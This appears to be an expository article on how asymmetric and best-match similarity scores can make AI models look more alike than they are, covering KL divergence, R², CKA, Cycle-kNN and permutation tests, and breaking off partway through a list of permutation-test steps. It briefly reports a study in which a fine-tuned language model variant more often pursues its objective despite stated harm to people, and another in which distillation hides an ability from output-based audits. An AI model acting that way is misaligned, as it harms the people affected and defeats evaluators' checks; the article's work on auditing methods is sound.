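# Asymmetric and Best-Match Similarity Metrics in Claims That Two AI Models Are Equivalent

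## What it means for two models to be equivalent

A similarity metric for AI models is a formula that scores how alike two models are. Researchers and companies use these scores to argue that one model derives from another, that a compressed model can stand in for the original, or that an update left a model's safety behaviour intact. Often the whole claim rests on one score. Some metrics are directional measures, meaning that the score can change when the two models swap places. Others produce a best-match score, the highest value found among many candidates, such as layers or possible parent models. Either design can make two models look more alike than they are. How much that matters depends on which of several meanings of "alike" the claim uses.

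### Weights, representations and outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer uses the weights to compute a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Each list is the model's representation of the text at that layer. The network uses the last representation to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which are called the output distribution.

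The last step has a simple form. Write f(x) for the final representation of a text x, and g(y) for a list of the same length that belongs to token y, known as the token's unembedding. The logit of y is the dot product of the two lists, and the probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

The output depends only on the product f(x)·g(y), so a network could stretch every f and shrink every g to compensate without changing its outputs.

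Training from scratch starts with random weights, called the random initialisation. Developers seldom train from scratch for each new purpose. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on new data, so the new model starts with the old one's weights, which then change during training. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs only the teacher's outputs, so it can have its own random initialisation, a different size and a different developer.

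### Five claims under one word

Someone who says that two models are "the same" may be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Same output distribution | Both models give nearly the same probabilities to the next token, on the texts that matter |
| Similar representations | The internal numbers of one model match those of the other after an agreed adjustment, such as reordering or rotation |
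| Common ancestry of weights | Both sets of weights go back to one random initialisation |
| Training on the other's outputs | One model's training data included text or probabilities that the other produced |
| Same behaviour on a safety property | Both models act alike on a stated kind of test, such as refusing harmful requests |

Claims about ancestry or training on another model's outputs concern the models' history, while the other claims describe the models as they are now. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) defines two models as independent, meaning they share no ancestry, if their training began from separate random initialisations, even if they were trained on the same data.

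Distillation can give two models nearly the same outputs while leaving them different in how fast they learn from further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 100 million weights on English alone and used it as the teacher of two students. One student started from random weights, and the other from a reference model that had already learned both English and Korean. Each student trained to reproduce the teacher's output distribution on text in both languages. In both cases the remaining KL divergence, a directional measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, approached zero, so all three models had nearly the same outputs. The researchers then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the reference model relearned Korean quickly, while the random-start student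 was about as slow as the teacher. An experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean had the same result.

So the random-start student matches the teacher's outputs without sharing its origin. The other student is harder to audit because its outputs resemble the teacher's, but its weights come from the reference model and still hold an ability that the outputs don't show. These models are very small, and the relearning speeds may not carry over to large ones, but one example is enough to show that matching outputs don't guarantee a shared origin.

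It is just as easy to produce related models that behave differently. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on the same 22 scenarios but with opposite endings, one accepting harm to people and the other avoiding it. The two variants score 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and comply with 5.5% and 5.0% of the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench. Given the same partial answer to an ordinary reasoning question, they would choose a different next token at only about 2% of positions. But on ManagerBench, which tests whether an AI agent pursues its assigned objective or avoids a stated risk to people, one variant avoids the harm in 25% of scenarios and the other in 56%.

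Tang and Yen then used the variants as teachers, training students from other base models on the variants' correct answers to science and reasoning questions with no safety content. With Granite-4.1-8B as the student, harm avoidance was 52% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 28% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 59% and 31%. In these cases, a safety disposition transferred through outputs alone, between models whose weights have different origins. The transfer was not reliable, since teachers built on a Mistral model had a weaker effect and the students' HarmBench results showed no consistent ordering by teacher. A claim that two models have the same safety behaviour therefore means little unless it specifies the property and the test.

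### Close outputs, distant representations

Output distributions and representations are closely related, since a model computes one from the other. For models of the form given above, a theorem makes this relation exact. If two models give identical probabilities on every input, and their final representations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, then one model's final representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. They are the same points in stretched or rotated coordinates. But separately trained models almost never match exactly, so the practical question is whether nearly equal outputs imply that the representations are nearly linear transformations of each other.

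Two models can have output distributions that are close in KL divergence and still have very different representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Their construction starts with a classifier in which the representations of each class form a cluster, pointing towards that class's unembedding. A second model shuffles the positions of the clusters and moves each unembedding along with its cluster. Every input's representation still points towards the right class, but each class has different neighbours, so the two models rank the other classes differently. Lengthening all the unembeddings then makes the softmax give nearly all the probability to the top class, which shrinks the difference on the other classes to almost nothing without changing any representation. In a simulation, the KL divergence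 fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

The same effect can occur in language models, because after most texts only a few tokens are plausible and the rest of the vocabulary has negligible probability. Nielsen and colleagues also found shuffled clusters in ordinary training. Two image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their distributions were not close, but the pair does show that models can perform equally well with different representations.

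*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reduces the problem to two outcomes. If one model gives a rare token a probability of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a million, the KL divergence from the first to the second is only about 0.006, although the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. If the probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a trillion, the divergence drops to about 0.00001 while the gap doubles to 13.8. KL divergence weights each gap by the probability the first model gives the outcome, so even a huge gap on a rare outcome adds almost nothing to the total.

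Their alternative, the logit distance, drops that weighting. It is the square root of the average, over inputs, of

‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits, each shifted to have mean zero. Every token counts equally, however improbable, and the measure is symmetric: swapping the models leaves it unchanged. Closeness in this distance does constrain the inside of the model. If d is the logit distance, m the length of the representation and μ the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary, then the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(mμ).

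KL divergence also gives an upper bound on d², but only when every token's probability is at least some floor τ. In that case, d² is at most the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a floor of one in a billion, that factor is about 1.7 trillion, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

The same paper includes a teacher-student experiment on generated bird images. The teacher learned to recognise 33 classes, and a linear classifier could also recover an attribute of each bird, such as crest colour, from the teacher's final representations. Some students were trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimise one of two versions of the logit distance.

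| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logit-distance students | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing among the 33 attribute values would give about 0.03. The KL student thus classified birds more accurately than its teacher but lost almost all the information about their attributes that a linear classifier could recover. Someone who checked only class accuracy would have judged the distillation successful.

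The experiment is a weaker test of the theorem because it does not hold KL divergence fixed. On these images, the students trained with the logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the student trained with KL did. The experiment does establish that good class accuracy after KL training is not evidence that a student has preserved the teacher's representations. The theory covers only the last representation before the output, and the experiments used image and synthetic data. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also concede that matching the logits of unlikely classes may teach a student noise.

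### Function and representation in linear networks

In a linear network, hidden representations and outputs can vary independently even without rare outcomes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers, in which a matrix W₁ turns the input into a hidden representation and a matrix W₂ turns that into the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but leaves the output exactly the same, because the two changes cancel. This allows so much freedom that the researchers could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without altering the network's outputs for them. Conversely, changing W₂ but not W₁ produces a network with the same hidden representations and different outputs.

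Whether a metric registers such a change depends on which transformations it ignores. Mean canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear transformation, so it would not detect Q. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a symmetric measure comparing how two representations arrange the same inputs, ignores rotation and uniform rescaling but not uneven stretching, so it could return a lower score for the same pair. Neither metric is wrong. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these measures, lists six families of transformation that researchers treat as harmless. The choice among them partly determines whether two models count as equivalent, before anyone examines the models.

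Braun and colleagues proved that a linear network whose output best withstands random noise in its weights must use representations with a structure fixed by the task. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data requires this structure. Ordinary training may well favour solutions that are robust to weight noise, which would explain why separately trained networks often have similar internal representations, but it doesn't guarantee that any given pair will. Representations can also vary without changing predictions in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden layer of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

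Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ clearly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs do not imply similar representations, and even high agreement on outputs may mean only that the test inputs were easy.

### Three questions for any similarity score

These cases suggest three things to ask of any score: similar in what respect, compared with what baseline, and chosen from how many candidates?

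The respect in which two models must be equivalent depends on the purpose of the comparison. An auditor who traces a model's weights to an earlier model needs evidence of ancestry. Detecting distillation, the aim of *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), requires evidence about training data. Model diffing, which finds what changed inside a model by comparing it with another version or model, requires evidence about representations. Checking that fine-tuning preserved safety behaviour requires evidence about how the model behaves on a named property. A score that is useful for one of these purposes can be useless for another, as the two Qwen variants with matching HarmBench results show.

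A similarity score also needs a null baseline, which is the average score for models that are unrelated in the sense being tested. Any two competent models of English will agree on many next tokens because the text often leaves little choice, so without a baseline, 90% agreement could be strong evidence of a link or no evidence at all. Changes also need a reference point. Tang and Yen fine-tuned a control model on material in the same format but with no safety content, and its harm avoidance was 49%, compared with 51% for the original model. The harm-accepting variant fell to 25%, and the control makes it reasonable to attribute that fall to the content of the variant's training rather than to fine-tuning itself.

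The number of comparisons matters because the highest of many scores tends to be high even when the models are unrelated. Two networks of 32 layers each have 1,024 possible layer pairs. If 21 models were all unrelated, a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in twenty would flag about ten of their 210 pairs. Someone who sees only the best layer pair or the most suspicious pair of models cannot judge its score without knowing how many pairs were compared.

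## Measures that depend on the direction of comparison

A directional measure gives two scores for each pair of models, but claims of similarity often report only one. The two scores can be far apart. For example, model A's representation might hold a single feature, a number with a variance of 1 across inputs, while model B's holds that feature and three more, all independent and each with a variance of 1. B then contains everything in A, but A lacks three quarters of B's variance.

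### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity is a common directional measure for representations. Researchers run both models on the same inputs and use linear regression to fit every feature of one model as a weighted sum of the other's features. The score, R², is the share of the target's variance that the fit accounts for. Write A and B for tables with one row per input and one column per feature, each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

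R²(B→A) = 1 − min ‖A − BM‖² / ‖A‖²,

where the minimum runs over all matrices M of the right size and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

In the example, B predicts A perfectly because the regression only has to copy the shared feature, so R²(B→A) = 1. A predicts only the shared feature out of B's four, so R²(A→B) = 0.25. A high R²(B→A) is therefore evidence that B includes what A has, but B may also have any number of features that A lacks. One-way matching of individual features, which some model diffing relies on, can also miss these extra features.

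Even evidence of inclusion depends on the number of test inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a score ignores invertible linear transformations of the predictor, all predictors with as many independent features as there are inputs get the same score, which for R² is 1. A wide layer tested on a few hundred texts can therefore get a perfect R² for any target, unless the researchers fit the regression on some inputs and score it on others.

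A high R² also does not establish that two models compute the same function. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that R² was, on average, only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. R² depended mainly on whether the representations were specific to the task.

In neuroscience, a one-way score overstated how closely some image-recognition networks match a monkey's visual cortex. Researchers had called the networks brain-like because their features predict the activity of neurons there. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University ran the regression in both directions. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' activity often contained units that the neurons could not predict. The test set had 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 of the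 same objects as outlines, drawings and other variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

Muzellec and Kar also compared monkeys with each other and found the two directions symmetric, so regression doesn't produce such a gap by itself. Some of the gap may still come from unrecorded neurons, because electrodes sample only a small part of the cortex, while researchers can read every unit of a network layer.

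### KL divergence in both directions

For output distributions P and Q, the KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)), with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

It measures how badly Q's probabilities fit outputs drawn from P. Because it weights each outcome by its probability under P, outcomes that are rare under P add little to the total, and swapping P and Q can change the result.

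Suppose that an update raises the probability of a harmful reply to some prompt from 0.001 to 0.05, and that all other replies keep their relative proportions. The two directions give, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

- from old to new: 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.95) ≈ −0.004 + 0.050 = 0.046
- from new to old: 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999) ≈ 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148

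Both numbers are small for a fiftyfold rise. In the old-to-new direction, the harmful reply slightly lowers the total, and the whole divergence comes from the small drop in the probability of all other replies. A harmless change can easily produce a divergence this large. If a model used to choose evenly between two wordings of a greeting and now chooses one 65% of the time, the old-to-new divergence is 0.047.

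The new-to-old divergence separates the two cases better, at 0.046 for the change of greeting and 0.148 for the harmful reply. If the old probability of the harmful reply is one in a million, the new-to-old divergence rises to 0.49, while the old-to-new divergence reaches only 0.051 and cannot exceed that while the new probability is 0.05. Someone looking for behaviour that an update added should therefore compute the divergence from new to old. Lost behaviour, such as a refusal that has become rare, produces a larger divergence from old to new. Evaluators cannot list all possible replies, so they estimate the divergence from a sample written by the model whose probabilities supply the weights. For the new-to-old divergence, that is the new model.

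Combining the two directions doesn't make the harmful change stand out. Their average is 0.097, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common symmetric version that compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, is 0.016. Averaging over prompts shrinks these numbers further. If one test prompt in a hundred invites the harmful reply and the model is unchanged on the rest, even the new-to-old figure falls to about 0.0015.

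### Overlapping sets and shared neighbours

Some comparisons reduce each model to a set, such as the features it has or the prompts it refuses. The containment of A in B is the share of A's items that B also has, |A∩B|/|A|. This measure is directional, so it can change when A and B are swapped. The Jaccard overlap is symmetric and divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets, |A∩B|/|A∪B|. If B has all of A's items and is four times as large, the containment of A in B is 1, while the containment of B in A and the Jaccard overlap are both 0.25.

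Jaccard overlap is the stricter score because it can never exceed the smaller of the two containments, but it can be the wrong one to use. For example, if an old model refuses 100 test prompts and its successor refuses the same 100 and 300 others, the Jaccard overlap is 0.25, which doesn't show that the update kept every old refusal. The containment of the old refusals in the new ones is 1, which does show this but leaves out the 300 new refusals.

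Cycle-kNN compares neighbourhoods in two steps. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in model Y's representation, and then, in model X's representation, the k nearest neighbours of each of those neighbours. The input counts as a success if it is among the neighbours found in the second step. The score from X to Y is the share of inputs that are successes, and swapping the models reverses the order of the two steps.

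Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that the order makes no difference when k is 1 and every nearest neighbour is unique, but that it can when k is 2 or more. Their counterexample has six inputs, which X places at 15, 26, 49, 60, 87 and 90 on a line and Y places at 34, 56, 58, 57, 63 and 37. With k = 2, a step to one of an input's two nearest neighbours in Y, then to one of that neighbour's two nearest neighbours in X, can return to the starting input for five of the six inputs. If the first step is in X and the second in Y, this is possible for only three.

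### Turning two scores into one

The simplest way to make a directional measure symmetric is to compute both directions and combine them, by taking their average, their harmonic mean or their minimum. Other measures are symmetric from the start. Linear CKA, in the notation used for R², is

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖).

For models A and B, this is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. On a finite sample, even unrelated representations score above zero, so the value needs to be compared with a null baseline. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between all pairs of inputs in one representation with the corresponding distances in the other.

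Shape metrics rotate one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference. For representations A and B, the Procrustes distance is the minimum of ‖A − BQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. A related metric measures the angle between A and BQ after the best rotation. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) explains why these metrics are symmetric while regression is not. A rotation has an inverse and preserves lengths, so rotating B to fit A leaves the same distance as rotating A to fit B. A regression may stretch, shrink or drop features, and the opposite regression may not be able to restore them.

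The table gives the scores for three pairs of models: the original A and B, the same pair after B's three extra features have tripled in size, and two models that have four features each but share only one.

| Measure | B contains A | B contains A, extra features tripled | Four features each, one in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² from B to A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| R² from A to B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
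| Average | 0.625 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes angle | 60° | 79° | 76° |

Averaging the scores from the two directions hides any imbalance between them. A score of 0.625 could mean that each model predicts 62.5% of the other, or that one direction scores much higher than the other. If one direction is perfect, the average can't fall below 0.5, even when the other is zero. Averaging can also cancel differences between mapping methods. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) found that stricter mappings separated candidate models of the mouse brain more sharply when predicting the brain from the models, and less sharply in the opposite direction. After averaging, the methods were roughly comparable.

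The harmonic mean, 2 × (product of the two scores) / (their sum), pulls the result towards the lower score. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to judge a training method meant to make vision networks match the brain in both directions. The share of the networks' variance that neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%, and the harmonic mean rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the drop in the forward score, from network to neurons, as modest. But solving the formula for that score gives a fall from roughly 50 or 60% to about 33%, so the plain average may not have risen, and whether the networks became more brain-like depends on how the two scores are combined.

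The minimum keeps only the lower of the two scores, so it can be the same in very different situations. It is 0.25 both when B contains A and when two models of equal size share a single feature.

CKA gives most weight to the features with the largest variance, so tripling the scale of B's extra features cuts it from 0.50 to 0.06. Mean canonical correlation ignores scale and averages over only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It is symmetric, but it still gives a full score when a model is compared with any larger model that contains it. A symmetric measure can therefore lead to the same error as one-way R².

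Shape metrics depend heavily on how the data are prepared and which adjustments are allowed. The angles in the table come from padding A with three columns of zeros. Williams and colleagues also allow principal component analysis, which would reduce B to its single direction of greatest variance. The angle would then be 0° if the shared feature varied slightly more than B's other features, but 90° if it varied slightly less, because B would lose that feature. Allowing only reordering of neurons makes a rotated copy count as different, and first rescaling every direction to equal variance discards all information about size.

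A shape metric obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Mean canonical correlation and CKA don't guarantee this kind of limit. Suppose one model has feature a, another has an unrelated feature b, and a third has both. Each single-feature model has a mean canonical correlation of 1 with the third model and 0 with the other single-feature model. The corresponding CKA values are 0.71 and 0. Someone who compared each version of a model only with the previous version could therefore find high similarity at every step and end with a model that has nothing in common with the first. With the Procrustes angle, which is a shape metric, each single-feature model is 45° from the third and 90° from the other, so the total change is no more than the sum of the steps.

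### The case for the minimum

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, derive the minimum from a definition of equivalence. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are equivalent with respect to a target Y, which can be a task or the input itself, if Z₂ adds no information about Y once Z₁ is known, and Z₁ adds none once Z₂ is known. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a layer's output adds no information to its input, because the layer computes the output from the input, but the input may contain information that the layer discarded.

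Information in this sense is hard to measure, and it doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore count only usable information, which is how much a specified family of predictors, such as linear ones, can improve prediction. With squared error and the full representation as the target, the share of Z₂ that Z₁ doesn't explain is 1 − R²(Z₁→Z₂). Equivalence requires this share to be zero in both directions, so they score a pair by the smaller of the two R² values.

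The derivation shows that perfect equivalence requires a perfect score in both directions, but it doesn't determine how to score imperfect matches. The minimum of the two scores is one option, but their product and harmonic mean also equal 1 only when both directions are perfect. The minimum has the advantage of being one of the two measured scores, and a value of 0.9 means that each model accounts for at least 90% of the other.

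Almudévar and Ortega also used model stitching to test how often the two directions differ. Stitching joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small connecting layer, then compares the joint network's accuracy with that of the network that supplied the upper layers. Across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, the difference was most often close to zero, probably because neighbouring layers are nearly identical. But many pairs worked far better in one direction than the other, so a single successful stitch is weak evidence that two representations are equivalent.

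The smaller of the two directional scores depends on the target and on which predictors are allowed. On a task that depends only on the shared feature, models A and B are equivalent in both directions, although the smaller R² between their full representations is 0.25. Almudévar and Ortega observed the same effect with images in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. With few exceptions, two networks were at least as similar on the 20-group task as on the 100-class task. Similarity was also higher when they allowed any linear map plus a shift than when they allowed only rotation and rescaling. All their networks were supervised image classifiers, and none was a transformer, the architecture of current language models. The argument from the definition still applies to language models, but asymmetry may be more or less frequent in them than in the networks tested.

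### Where symmetric scores mislead

A low symmetric similarity score can wrongly suggest that one model no longer contains another's solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) encountered this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, when they tried to make networks solve a familiar task in a new way. They used recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry an internal state forward. They first trained a reference network, then trained a second network with a penalty for resembling the first.

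A penalty on CKA would have been useless, because training could satisfy it without finding a new solution. The second network could keep the reference's solution in a few dimensions and fill the others with large, irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan show that if the solution occupies k dimensions and there are P test points, this activity can lower CKA to about √(k/P) and the R² from the reference to the new network to k/P. With 2 dimensions and 10,000 points, these values are 0.014 and 0.0002. The R² from the new network to the reference stays at exactly 1. The middle column of the table shows a small version of this case, where both CKA and the minimum fall.

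Qian and Pehlevan make the same claim about RSA, which is true of versions that correlate the two lists of distances but not of the version in their appendix, which uses the cosine between the lists. The limit they derive for the cosine equals the average distance divided by the root-mean-square distance, and this ratio does not shrink as the number of points grows. For the middle column, if the features are normally distributed, the correlation is 0.06 and the cosine is 0.49.

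They therefore penalised the R² from the new network to the reference. In one task, networks had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 networks trained without the penalty, from different random starts, held the running total along a line of stable states. The penalised networks used oscillating activity instead.

This is strong evidence against relying on CKA or the minimum to detect a surviving solution, but not against symmetric measures in general. Qian and Pehlevan note that canonical correlation analysis would also have closed the loophole, with slightly more computation. That fits the table, where mean canonical correlation is 1 whenever B contains A. This property makes it a good test of whether a solution survives, though a poor test of equivalence.

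### When the direction is itself a finding

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the difference between directions is itself a finding, one that symmetric measures cannot detect. They used matched inputs, such as pictures and their captions, to compare 58 models of language, images and three-dimensional point clouds. Nearly all the models were trained on only one kind of data. Cycle-kNN was higher from images to language (0.577) than from language to images (0.566), a gap of 0.011. The gap was 0.030 between point clouds and language and 0.046 between point clouds and images. They conclude that models of every kind converge towards the structure of language.

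The gap seems real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The image–language gap is 0.010, much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.07 across model pairs, although 530 of the 638 pairs differ in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found in synthetic data that a difference in density, meaning how tightly a model packs its inputs together, can produce the asymmetry on its own. Language models do pack their representations tightly at the layers in question. The gap may therefore reflect density, without any movement of one kind of model towards another. The study did not follow any model through training to look for such movement. Each score is also the highest over all pairs of layers. The meaning of the direction is unsettled too. In the main argument, a high score comes from tight neighbourhoods in the representation used for the first step, but in the commentary on the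 six-point example, it comes from tight neighbourhoods in the representation used for the return.

Other directional measures can favour opposite directions. Almudévar and Ortega's argument implies that an early layer should predict a later one better than the reverse, since the later layer can only lose information. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) reports that late layers predict early ones much better than the reverse in the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b. It uses Information Imbalance, which takes each text's nearest neighbour in one representation and checks how near it is in the other. The two results are compatible because keeping information is different from keeping the same neighbours. A claim that X predicts Y better than Y predicts X is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the kind of prediction.

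*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives advice that is sensible as a default. It recommends symmetric measures when the aim is only to measure how alike two systems are, and directional ones mainly for training one system to match another, where KL divergence is useful even though its values are hard to interpret. It also concedes that symmetric measures can hide which system contains more information or more noise.

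Two symmetric measures can disagree almost completely, so the choice between symmetric and directional measures is not the only one that matters. In one example, one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other does the reverse. Regression treats the two systems as identical, while RSA finds them very dissimilar. With 100 neurons in each system and signals of equal strength, R² is 1 in both directions, so the minimum of the two is also 1, but CKA is 0.02. The minimum R² and CKA are both symmetric. They differ because regression depends on which signals are present, while CKA depends on how much of the activity each signal takes up.

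The recommendation fits a claim that two models are equivalent, which has to hold in both directions. A claim that an update preserved something only has to hold in one, so the relevant score is how well the new model predicts the old one. A symmetric score would count anything the update added as a loss. In either case, the researcher can publish both directions without extra work, but should decide which one the claim depends on before seeing the results, because picking the higher score afterwards would give models A and B a perfect score.

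## How choosing the best match raises a score, and how permutation tests correct it

The higher of two directional scores is a best-match score with only two candidates. Comparisons of whole networks usually have many more. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest value, as Zhang and colleagues did with Cycle-kNN. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why this makes unrelated models look alike. First, each layer pair has a chance score above zero, which for CKA and several other measures rises with the width of the layers (the number of features in each representation). Second, taking the maximum raises the reported score further, and this increase grows with the number of layers. Larger models tend to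 be both wider and deeper, so models can appear to become more alike as they get larger even if they do not.

### Chance similarity in wide layers

Two unrelated features almost never have a correlation of exactly zero on a finite set of inputs. With n inputs, the square of their correlation averages 1/(n − 1). For 1,024 inputs that is about 0.001, which is negligible for one pair. But the numerator of CKA, ‖BᵀA‖², sums these squares over every pair of features, one from each model. Two representations with 1,024 features each have more than a million pairs, so the squares of the accidental correlations add up to about 1,000. The denominator also grows, but not fast enough to cancel this.

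If both models have d independent features of equal variance, the null baseline of CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). Gröger and colleagues also analyse models in which every feature mixes a shared signal with private noise. If two such models would have a CKA of c on an unlimited number of inputs, their CKA on n inputs is about (cn + d)/(n + d), which approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the shared signal is. The table gives values for 1,024 inputs and c = 0.25.

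| Features per layer | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, models with a true value of 0.25 | Nearest-neighbour overlap, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

With 8,192 features per layer, a CKA of 0.9 therefore says almost nothing about whether two models have anything in common.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, in the last column, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. If the models are unrelated, each set of neighbours is a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, so a neighbour in one set has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the other. The null baseline is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width. For the table's k = 10, this is 10/1,023, or 0.0098.

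Real features are correlated with each other, so real baselines for CKA are lower than those in the table. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles of the inputs:

null baseline = √(r_A r_B) / (n − 1).

Here r is the effective dimension of a representation. It is 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction and rises to d if the variance is spread equally over d directions. Models A and B from the previous section have effective dimensions of 1 and 4, so their baseline is 2/(n − 1), or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. A wide layer raises the baseline only to the extent that its activity varies in many directions.

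In practice, wider layers tend to have higher chance levels. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare image models from the same family, which differed in width but not in training method. The correlation between two models' combined width and the chance level of their CKA was 0.88.

Using more inputs lowers the baseline. In the table's setting, with 1,024 features, going from 1,024 inputs to 100,000 cuts it from 0.50 to 0.01. Debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and adjusts the remaining terms, has a baseline of zero at any width. Width hardly affects some other measures, such as RSA, whose chance level stays near zero when it correlates the two lists of distances. The chance level of mean canonical correlation is highest when there are about as many features as inputs.

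The most extreme case in the study is a version of CKA that treats two inputs as similar only if they are very close together. In nearly every model, each input then counts as similar to itself and almost nothing else. Vision and language models scored close to 1 on this measure, but for most model pairs the score was no higher than expected by chance.

### The highest of many chance scores

Suppose the layer-pair scores of two unrelated models are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A pair that the researchers chose beforehand would score 0.10 on average. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and the highest of 144 such scores averages about 0.153. For two 32-layer models, which have 1,024 layer pairs, the highest score averages about 0.165, even though these models are no more similar than the 12-layer ones.

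Gröger and colleagues prove a general limit on this inflation. If M is the number of layer pairs, μ the mean chance score and σ a measure of its spread, then

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant that need not exceed 3. The limit holds even if the scores depend on each other, as long as high scores are about as rare as they would be in a normal distribution. Because √(log M) grows very slowly, most of the inflation comes from the first hundred or so comparisons. In the example, going from one layer pair to 144 adds 0.053, and going from 144 to 1,024 adds only 0.012. That is still enough to create a false trend if the claim is that deeper models are slightly more alike.

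Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so 1,024 layer pairs behave like a smaller number of independent pairs, which reduces the inflation. Differences between layers can increase it, because the chance level of CKA depends on each layer's effective dimension and so varies across layer pairs. The maximum for unrelated models then tends to lie near the largest of these chance levels, and a single layer with a high effective dimension can raise it.

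### The permutation test, step by step

A formula for the inflation would need to take all of this into account, along with every choice the researchers made in preparing the data. Gröger and colleagues instead measure it with a permutation test, which repeats the whole analysis on inputs that no longer correspond. For two models A and B, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs. Score every layer pair and record the maximum, T.
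2. Put the inputs of model B in a random order, and use this same order for every layer of B. The first input in A might now stand opposite the 708th in B.
3. Score every layer pair again and record the new maximum, whichever layer pair it comes from.
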